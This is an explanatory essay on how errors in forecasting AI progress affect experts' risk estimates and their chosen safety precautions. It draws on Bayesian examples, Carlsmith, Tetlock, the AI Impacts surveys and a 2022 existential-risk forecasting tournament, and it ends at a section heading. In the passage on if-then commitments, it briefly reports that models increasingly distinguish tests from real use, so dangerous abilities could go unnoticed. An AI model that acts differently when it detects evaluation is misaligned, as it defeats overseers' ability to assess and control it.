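# How the Timing of AI Forecast Errors Changes Which Safety Precautions Experts Endorse

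## How a forecasting error can change a view of risk and a choice of precaution

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the year by which machines will, with a stated probability, be able to do a given task. Researchers have published such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, and governments, companies and charities now rely on them to decide how much to spend on safety and how soon to legislate. Many of the forecasts have been wrong. In the last decade, experts have more often expected abilities too late than too early, and the dates that AI researchers gave in three large surveys moved earlier between 2016 and 2023.

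A person's timeline is their forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as the year by which they think this is 50% likely. A timing error is the gap between the forecast date and the actual date. A forecaster has a fast surprise when an ability arrives earlier or a test result is stronger than they expected, and a slow surprise when the ability arrives later or the result is weaker.

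Researchers know much less about how experts respond to a forecasting error than about the errors themselves. After a surprise, some experts come to think AI is more dangerous and others do not, and experts in either group may start to favour different safety measures. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies the timing of an error and measures the effect on their views. The evidence comes instead from repeated surveys, forecasting tournaments, studies that question people before and after they see a result, and researchers who have publicly changed their minds.

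### The date, the risk and the precaution

Someone who says that AI is moving faster than expected and that companies should therefore pause is making three judgements. The first is about when advances in AI will arrive. The second is a risk estimate, the probability a person gives to a stated harm from AI, such as human extinction or a large epidemic. The third is the choice of a precaution, a measure intended to reduce harm, such as more safety research, limits on the release of a model, outside testing or slower development. A person can change any one of these judgements without changing the others.

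An earlier arrival date raises the risk estimate only for people who think more time makes AI safer, because safety research needs years to mature or because legislatures are slow. People who think the machines themselves are the danger, whenever they are built, have no such reason to change their estimate. Someone could even think a later arrival is more dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a pause in AI development during which hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that progress is explosive once the pause ends.

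A changed estimate of risk also need not change which precaution someone prefers. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, the average living person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) held death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it today with a probability x of killing everyone lengthens expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. A person using this calculation could raise their risk estimate from 4% to 40% and still prefer launching now to never launching. The calculation counts only people now alive. Someone who also counts future generations could agree on every probability and still refuse a far smaller risk.

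Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety work continues, and asks how long it is worth waiting to launch. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon shrinks. Very slow progress usually does too, because waiting reduces the danger only a little. The longest delays are best when progress is between these extremes. A person's view of how quickly safety research reduces the risk can therefore affect their choice of precaution as much as their view of the danger.

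### Bayes' rule with two invented worlds

An update is a change in a stated probability or date, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the update that a piece of evidence warrants. In odds form, the odds of one hypothesis against another after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

A hypothetical forecaster considers two worlds. In the fast world, AI progresses quickly and the risk of catastrophe is 12%. In the slow world, the risk is 2%. She gives the fast world a probability of 20% and the slow world 80%, so her total risk estimate is 20% of 12% plus 80% of 2%, or 4.0%. Then a model passes a test that she thought it was three times as likely to pass in the fast world. Her odds on the fast world rise from 20 to 80 to 60 to 80, a probability of 43%. Her total risk estimate is now 43% of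 12% plus 57% of 2%, or 6.3%.

She has not changed her mind about how dangerous either world is. Her total risk rises from 4.0% to 6.3% only because her timeline has changed. A colleague who gives both worlds a 4% risk should not change his total on the same evidence. His probability for the fast world also rises from 20% to 43%, but any weighted average of 4% and 4% is 4%. An observer who saw only the two totals might think he had ignored the evidence, even though he updated his timeline exactly as much as she did.

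A change in timeline alone can raise the forecaster's estimate to 12% at most, the figure she would give if she were certain that she lived in the fast world. If she reports 30% after a fast surprise, she must also have raised her estimate of the risk in fast worlds. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs her conditional forecasts, the probabilities she gives on the assumption that something else happens first. Here those are the 12% and the 2%.

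People do not update this precisely in practice. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI experts are similar, they could change their views too much after a run of minor product announcements and too little after one decisive result. The size of an update would then be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

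### What a consistent forecaster can expect of herself

Suppose the forecaster is still waiting for the test result and thinks the model has a 60% chance of passing in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. Overall, she gives it a 28% chance of passing. A pass would raise her risk estimate to 6.3%, and a failure would lower it to 3.1%. Weighted by their probabilities of 28% and 72%, these average 4.0%, which is her current estimate. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, calls this the martingale property of Bayesian updating and notes that real political beliefs often violate it by drifting in predictable directions.

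In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern he has seen in others and himself. A new AI model comes out that is better than the last, and people who were not worried about catastrophe become much more worried. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but Carlsmith criticizes becoming more worried after seeing progress one already expected.

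He first shows that a rational person can sometimes predict the likely direction of an update, contrary to a common misreading. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, at that time a model well in the future, will be "scary smart", and puts the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their overall probability of doom is 42%. When the model appears, that probability has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so a rise is likely even though the average expected change is zero.

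The same reasoning limits how much a person can expect their risk estimate to rise. They should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will grow x-fold. Otherwise, the average of their future estimates would exceed their present one, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case. For example, nobody should be more than 50% confident that their risk estimate will double. Carlsmith applies this to an estimate by the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI catastrophe, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%. If seeing a single impressive model would raise it that far, they should have been extremely confident beforehand that no such model was coming.

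Some people with low estimates of AI risk should still expect to grow more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill him, so he puts his risk of death at 8%. One mile down, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that he sees no sign, in which case his estimate rises to 10%, then falls again if the drop proves small. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but not certain, and probably survivable, should grow a little more worried with each year that passes without a slowdown. The increase should be small, just as the missing sign should not take the passenger from 8% to 50%, because he already expected not to see one.

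In a 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that somebody would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, the conditional risk he was implicitly assigning once such systems existed. When he imagined facing them, 8% seemed far too low, and soon after publication he more than doubled his estimate. He could have made this revision without changing his 65% timing forecast, because the fault he found was in the conditional risk.

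He attributes such mistakes to a gap between explicit belief and what he calls the gut, which treats a distant machine as unreal until it is on the screen. This explanation is plausible but hard to test from outside. Someone who becomes more worried after a model's release may be reacting to progress that was faster than they expected, reconsidering the conditional risk, or feeling vividly what they had believed only in the abstract. Researchers can distinguish the first cause from the other two only by asking what the person had predicted before the release.

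Carlsmith also argues against enforcing consistency too strictly. If the old estimate was careless, someone who revises it slowly for the sake of appearances will only stay wrong for longer, and he would rather people "just say oops". The limit shows that two estimates fit badly together, but not which one is wrong. He adds that people may have only part of the evidence in mind at any moment, so some day-to-day swings may mean little.

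A longer series of estimates allows a sharper check. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that for a Bayesian, the expected movement in a belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. One can measure movement by squaring each change in the probability p, and uncertainty by p × (1 − p). For the forecaster awaiting her test result, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both about 0.020. If an expert's probability swings between 10% and 40% year after year without settling, it moves a great deal while uncertainty falls little, and over enough forecasts that is a sign of overreaction.

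### Being right but "off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best evidence on how experts respond when events contradict them, though it comes from politics and economics. For almost 20 years he asked specialists, most with doctorates and on average 12 years of experience, to give probabilities for outcomes such as a government's fortunes at the next election. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, he contrasted "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, with "foxes", who combine many small ones. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, foxes surprised by events revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

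In the invented example, the rule raises the probability of the fast world from 20% to 43%. With those fractions, a fox would raise it only to about 33% and a hedgehog to about 24%. Their total risk estimates would then be 5.3% and 4.4%, compared with 6.3% after a full update. We should therefore expect a confident theorist to respond only a little to a fast surprise, even when the evidence is good.

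Tetlock catalogued the arguments experts used to defend their theories. Some said that the forecast's conditions were never met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said that the predicted event had very nearly happened. Some said they had made "the right mistake" because it is better to err on the side of safety, and others that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to have done better. The defence most relevant here is that the forecast was right but "off on timing", meaning that the event has not happened yet but will.

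This defence is sometimes sound. Dates are harder to forecast than tendencies, and a person who expected an ability in 2025 and sees it in 2028 was more right than wrong. But without a final date, nothing can ever count against the defence. Collins points to another problem with appealing to long-run trends. Tetlock's hedgehogs held opposed ideologies, so most of them had to be wrong about where history was heading. Experts also often claimed a near miss for themselves, but almost none accepted the same excuse from a rival.

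People on both sides of the argument about AI risk can defend a failed forecast by saying they were wrong only about timing. If AI advances more slowly than expected, someone who predicted early danger can say that the danger is merely late. If it advances faster, someone who predicted a distant and safe arrival can say that only the date was wrong and the safety argument stands. Whether this defence is honest depends on the original argument. A forecaster who always gave fast and slow progress the same risk is right to keep the same estimate after a fast surprise. But if the forecaster thought the risk was low because there were decades to prepare, that reason no longer holds, and he should either raise his estimate or give a new argument.

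### Early, late, and too late to matter

Timing also refers to when a forecaster discovers an error, which is separate from the error's direction. The discovery may come before or after a precaution has to be chosen, depending on the precaution's lead time, the period between deciding to prepare it and the day it works. The latest useful starting date is the date the danger arrives minus the lead time.

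A testing institute might need six years to win legal powers and hire competent staff. If experts expect a dangerous AI ability in 2040, its founders can wait until 2034 to start. If the ability arrives in 2031 instead, they should have started by 2025. An expert who recognises the error in 2024 can still support the institute. One who recognises it in 2029 also expects the ability in 2031 and may estimate the same risk, but the institute would be ready too late for the first dangerous systems, so she has to look for a precaution that works within two years.

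Long research programmes, new regulators, treaties and specialist training take years, while limits on a model's release take weeks or months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Pauses belong in both groups, because a single company can halt a training run at short notice, but a pause among rival states requires an agreement and a way to detect violations, and takes about as long to prepare as any other treaty.

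If AI advances faster than expected, a person can change which precaution they endorse without changing their risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 4% in every scenario might abandon a 15-year research programme in favour of release limits because the programme would finish too late. If AI advances more slowly than expected, measures that take years can become worth starting.

Acting early can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. An institute designed for AI arriving in 2030 could spend ten years writing rules for machines quite unlike the ones that arrive in 2040. Bostrom adds political risks. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would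 help, and those who give warnings may lose credibility if the warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows. He gives no data on how often these things happen, and he allows that a failed call for a pause might instead raise funding for safety work. Delay also postpones the technology's benefits, which for Bostrom include medicine that might prevent many of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day.

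One response is to tie the precaution to an ability rather than a date. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to apply specified safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. An error in the timeline then does less damage, provided the safeguards are ready and the tests can detect the ability. Detection has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

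### Four kinds of evidence

A repeated cross-section is a survey that researchers repeat with a new sample. It can show that opinion in a group has moved, as the surveys of AI researchers did for expected dates, but not that any person changed their mind, because the field may have grown and newcomers may think differently from those already in it. It also cannot link a change in one answer to a change in another. If the typical date moves earlier and the typical risk estimate rises, different people may account for the two changes.

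In a panel study, the same people answer the same questions in each round, so researchers can see who changed their answers and by how much. They can check whether the people who shortened their timelines also raised their risk estimates or came to favour a different precaution. The cause of a change remains uncertain, because new models, new laws, public letters and many other events in the year between rounds could also affect answers. People who drop out may also differ from those who stay. Panels are most informative when they also collect conditional forecasts. One panel of experts, questioned in 2025 and again in 2026, gave separate risk figures for slow and rapid progress, which the two-worlds calculation requires.

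In a before-and-after study, people give an estimate, learn a result, and give the estimate again. If the interval is short, little else can explain the change, so this design comes closest to showing that a surprise caused an update. Some doubt remains without a comparison group that did not see the result, because participants can guess that the researchers hope to see a change, and being asked to think again may itself shift an answer. These studies also tend to cover only one result and one harm, and people's immediate reactions may not last.

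Experts' personal statements can explain why their views changed and in what order, which other kinds of evidence mostly can't. But they are weak proof unless the earlier view is on record. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and a researcher who remembers always being uneasy about AI may be making the same mistake in good faith. Public figures also have reputations and employers to consider. Carlsmith's account of his change is stronger evidence than most because both the 5% and the 65% were in print before he disowned the 5%.

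## Three surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds asked people who publish at the field's leading venues when machines will match human abilities, how good or bad the consequences will be, and how much priority safety research deserves. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same. Each round drew its own sample of researchers instead of following the same people over time.

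Between 2022 and 2023, the typical expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Respondents did not rate catastrophe as more likely, and their support for safety research barely changed. Support had grown much more between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date hardly moved.

### Who answered, and how the organisers combined the answers

The 2016 survey had responses from 352 researchers. In 2022 the organisers invited about 4,270 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In October 2023 they expanded from two venues to six. They invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 (about 14%) replied.

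The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. They were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt human science in the meantime.

Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years by which they thought HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Both formats measure the same belief, but they produced very different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The organisers do not know which wording gives more accurate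 forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

This effect of wording is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, but it does not explain the shift, because the organisers used both wordings in both years. When they compared only the people who were given fixed probabilities, the expected waiting time still fell by far too much to be due to chance.

To combine the answers, the organisers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability of HLMI by any future year. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If one person gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so the combined date is 2040 even though neither person put the chance near 50%.

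A confident minority can also have a large effect on the combined forecast for the early years. The 2023 forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which would be the result if every respondent said 10%, or if one in ten was certain and the rest said zero. The method also cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come, because every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Tom Adamczewski's later reanalysis of the 2023 data. He released his code, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on such choices.

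### Dates, risks and precautions in each round

The table lists the dates alongside the answers on risk and safety research. "Extremely bad" outcomes include human extinction, and "extremely good" outcomes include rapid growth in human flourishing.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date:** HLMI 50% likely by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| **Date:** all occupations automatable, 50% likely by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
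| **Risk:** median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Risk:** mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
| **Risk:** share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Precaution:** share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. That shift is no larger than a correction the organisers made to the 2022 date, which they first published as 2059 and changed to 2060 after improving their code and data cleaning. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, so judging by this question, AI had progressed roughly as expected over those six years.

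Over the same six years, the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68%. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but even allowing for sampling error, the rise was between 10 and 28 percentage points. Something other than an earlier forecast date must explain most of the rise.

The other answers suggest that researchers were taking the arguments about safety more seriously. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while that of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The organisers also described a concern raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a very capable system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. Respondents in 2022 rated this problem as more important, more urgent and harder to solve than respondents in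 2016 had.

From 2022 to 2023 almost the reverse happened. The HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell too, by ten percentage points, which is too much for chance alone in samples of 559 and 2,704. Someone who believes that a shorter wait makes AI more dangerous would have expected both the mean and the share to rise. The mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so respondents had not simply become more optimistic. On average, they moved some of their probability from both extremes to the outcomes in between.

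Support for safety research went from 68% in 2022 (263 answers) to 70% in 2023 (1,329 answers). With samples of this size, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. That range is consistent with a modest response to the earlier date, but not with one as large as the rise before 2022.

These dates are forecasts, and their errors can't be measured directly until HLMI arrives. But a 13-year revision implies that respondents in 2023 thought the previous year's forecast was much too late. Their forecasts for narrower abilities changed far less. The organisers asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year.

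### A gap of 70 years between tasks and occupations

The organisers also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is either a collection of tasks or one complicated task, and HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet the 2023 respondents gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

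Grace and her co-authors say they do not know why. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. These respondents had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may give the date when employers will adopt the machines, though the question was about feasibility.

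A third set of answers is closer to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had advanced since they began working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years in answers to the direct question about HLMI and 93 years in answers to the question about occupations.

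The two expected dates changed differently. The date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, though neither date moved meaningfully earlier in that period.

Other answers from that period do not suggest that progress came faster than researchers expected either. In 2016, 67% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 56% in 2022. Of 18 tasks that the organisers asked about in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in the newer surveys. Part of that shift may be an artefact, because the organisers kept tasks on the list that AI could arguably do already, and respondents asked in 2022 how many years a task would take could not give a date before 2022.

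### Why the risk answers did not rise with the earlier date

Every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The answers are conditional on HLMI existing, so expecting it sooner should raise the probability respondents give the worst outcome only if they think early HLMI is more dangerous than late HLMI, and perhaps most of them do not.

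Respondents' views of what would follow HLMI also seem to have stayed the same. In both 2022 and 2023, the organisers presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. This is consistent with respondents having changed their forecast date for HLMI and little else. That explains why the mean risk did not rise, but not why it fell.

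The organisers also asked some respondents, without the assumption about HLMI, for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. This question is a poor guide to change because only 149 people answered it in 2022. In a sample that small, a share near one half is uncertain by about 8 points either way. A version about the next 100 years would be a better test, since an earlier arrival of HLMI puts more of the danger inside that period, but the organisers first asked it in 2023.

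The constant median of 5% is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks, because many people answer probability questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. That share fell to 38% in 2023, but the median stayed at 5%. If the 2022 share had been just over 50%, the median could have jumped to 10%. Grace and her co-authors also cite a 2019 survey of 524 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

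The question about safety research has a different weakness. Respondents rated how much society should prioritise such research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", so their answers measure the gap between the effort they want and the effort they think already exists. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to address AI regulation in 2023. If respondents thought society was doing more about safety than in 2022, some could have wanted a higher level of effort than before and still given the same answer. The rise of two points may therefore understate the increase in the effort they wanted.

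The answers about Russell's concern avoid that problem. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the concern a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and the 2022 answers had the same pattern. If the earlier date had made respondents feel that time was running out, we would most expect that to show in how they valued working on the problem today.

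Support for safety research may depend on harms well short of extinction. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. People with these worries could want more safety research regardless of when they expected HLMI. Optimists could want it too. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

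The change in the sample probably explains little. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML, and seniority made little difference to the risk estimates. However, according to the preprint, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if the 2022 sample had included none of these people and the 2023 sample had included only them, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

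The events of the intervening year are harder to discount. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then the more capable GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released competing chatbots. Two widely publicised open letters called for a pause in training the most powerful models and warned of extinction, respectively. Respondents therefore saw unexpectedly fast progress and a public argument about danger at almost the same time, and we cannot separate the two effects using their answers.

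If the letters had persuaded many researchers, risk estimates should have risen. In both years, most respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research (59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023). Some researchers may have become more worried while others reacted against the publicity, but averages from two different samples cannot show this.

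### Dietterich's criticism and the organisers' replies

The organisers invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American reports that he argues many of them are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and so encourage the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objects to questions that require respondents to assume HLMI will exist.

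The 2023 answers provide little evidence that this assumption inflated the risk estimates. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% with the assumption, while the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 16.2% without it. If respondents were answering consistently, and AI weaker than HLMI is less dangerous, the figure without the assumption should be lower.

The format of the questions is a more likely cause of the difference. Respondents who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less to give to each, and a question about extinction alone draws attention to extinction. Some respondents may also consider "severe disempowerment" milder than an extremely bad outcome. This supports Dietterich's broader point that wording matters. Answers to the two questions differ by seven points, more than the five-point change in the mean between 2022 and 2023.

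The organisers reply that the result does not depend on one wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that everyone who completed the survey answered two of four questions about extinction or something similar. The median was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. She concludes that the median researcher gives such an outcome at least a 5% chance. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects a single badly worded question, but a weaker one to Dietterich, who thinks the questions share a slant. Several questions with the same slant could produce similar estimates that are all too high.

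Low participation is a separate problem, since about six in seven of those invited in 2023 did not answer. If people who worry about AI are more willing to spend time on a survey about its future, the results will overstate how worried the field is. Grace and her co-authors found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about the traits they could compare. But they could not check whether worried and unworried researchers responded equally often, because nobody knows the views of those who did not answer.

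Both criticisms apply more to the level of the risk estimates than to the change in them. A slanted question that raises everyone's answer by the same amount in both years does not affect the difference between 2022 and 2023. Participation bias would affect that difference only if the bias had changed. If more sceptics had followed Dietterich's example in 2023, the average risk estimate among the remaining respondents should have risen, but it fell.

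### Preferred speed, and surveys since 2023

In 2023 the organisers added a question asking which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of those who answered, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more people preferred faster progress (39%) than slower (35%) in this survey, where the expected date had just moved 13 years earlier.

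Because the organisers had not asked this before, nobody can tell whether the earlier date had changed people's preferences. The answers also don't measure support for a policy, since a person could feel more hopeful about slower progress and still oppose a law to bring it about. The instruction to assume equal effects removes a common objection to slowing down, that rivals would not, so support for a real slowdown might have been lower.

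Seventy percent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, twice the 35% who preferred slower AI progress. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want AI to slow down, so a researcher's support for safety research was not a reliable guide to their view on speed.

AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The expected date therefore seems to have moved earlier again, and concern about safety seems to have persisted, but the title does not show whether risk estimates or support for precautions also rose.

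Earlier dates would at least have been a move in the right direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that AI experts did better than the general public but still expected slower progress than occurred.

Two later surveys worded the question about speed differently. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to one survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of respondents to the other favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced models).

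These figures are higher than the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but the questions are too different to establish a steady rise. Someone content with the current speed could still object to developing AI as quickly as possible, and in 2023, 62% of respondents chose either the current speed or something slower. The 2026 figure is better evidence of a real change, because only people who want slower progress than now should choose slowing or stopping. But that question concerned only frontier AI, and a researcher might want to slow work on a few companies' largest models while hoping that the rest of the field speeds up.

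## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its sequel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the risk that AI would wipe out humanity and the probabilities of nearer events, some of which have since happened. Some of the tournament's forecasts can therefore already be checked, unlike the survey dates for HLMI, and the institute published scores for the first 38 questions in 2025.

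AI progressed much faster than most participants expected. The institute's account of the scoring gives no new risk estimates, so the tournament shows how wrong the forecasts were but not whether participants changed their views of risk in response. A smaller project in 2023 partly addresses this gap, because its 22 participants said in advance which events would change their estimates of AI risk, and by how much.

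### Four months of paid argument

The institute recruited 169 people. Some were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and the others were specialists in AI and other possible threats to humanity's survival. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, wrote out their reasons and refined both in discussion with a team. Each team also summarized its members' main arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

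The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, because nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction in 2100. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The most accurate predictions of others' forecasts earned the highest scores, and participants who combined good predictions with persuasive written arguments received bonuses. These rewards gave participants a reason to understand the other side's views, but they could score well without changing their own.

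The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they were not typical of their field. According to a passage from the tournament report that one reader quoted, 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

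Estimates this small may also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view, but the organisers had not tested this.

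Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They argue that this is puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Both findings concern the worried side, however, and do not explain why the superforecasters did not change their views.

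Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gave more ordinary explanations. One said that his dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complicated matters in written comment threads. Many people also dropped out, and one reader put the rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

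### Different risks, similar spending

The organisers also asked about precautions in surveys before and after the tournament. Participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, then did the same with the time of 100 new researchers. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share each time, although the experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI was about eight times as high.

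A third question asked participants how they would spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI again came first, except among superforecasters in the later survey, who put nuclear weapons ahead of it. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time but deserved less money than nuclear risk overall. That would be consistent with their estimate that a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

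Large differences in risk estimates therefore had little effect on where people wanted additional money to go. The questions covered only money and researchers' time, which are the least controversial precautions. People who agree on funding might still disagree about a law that restricts what companies can build.

### An Olympiad gold medal ten years early

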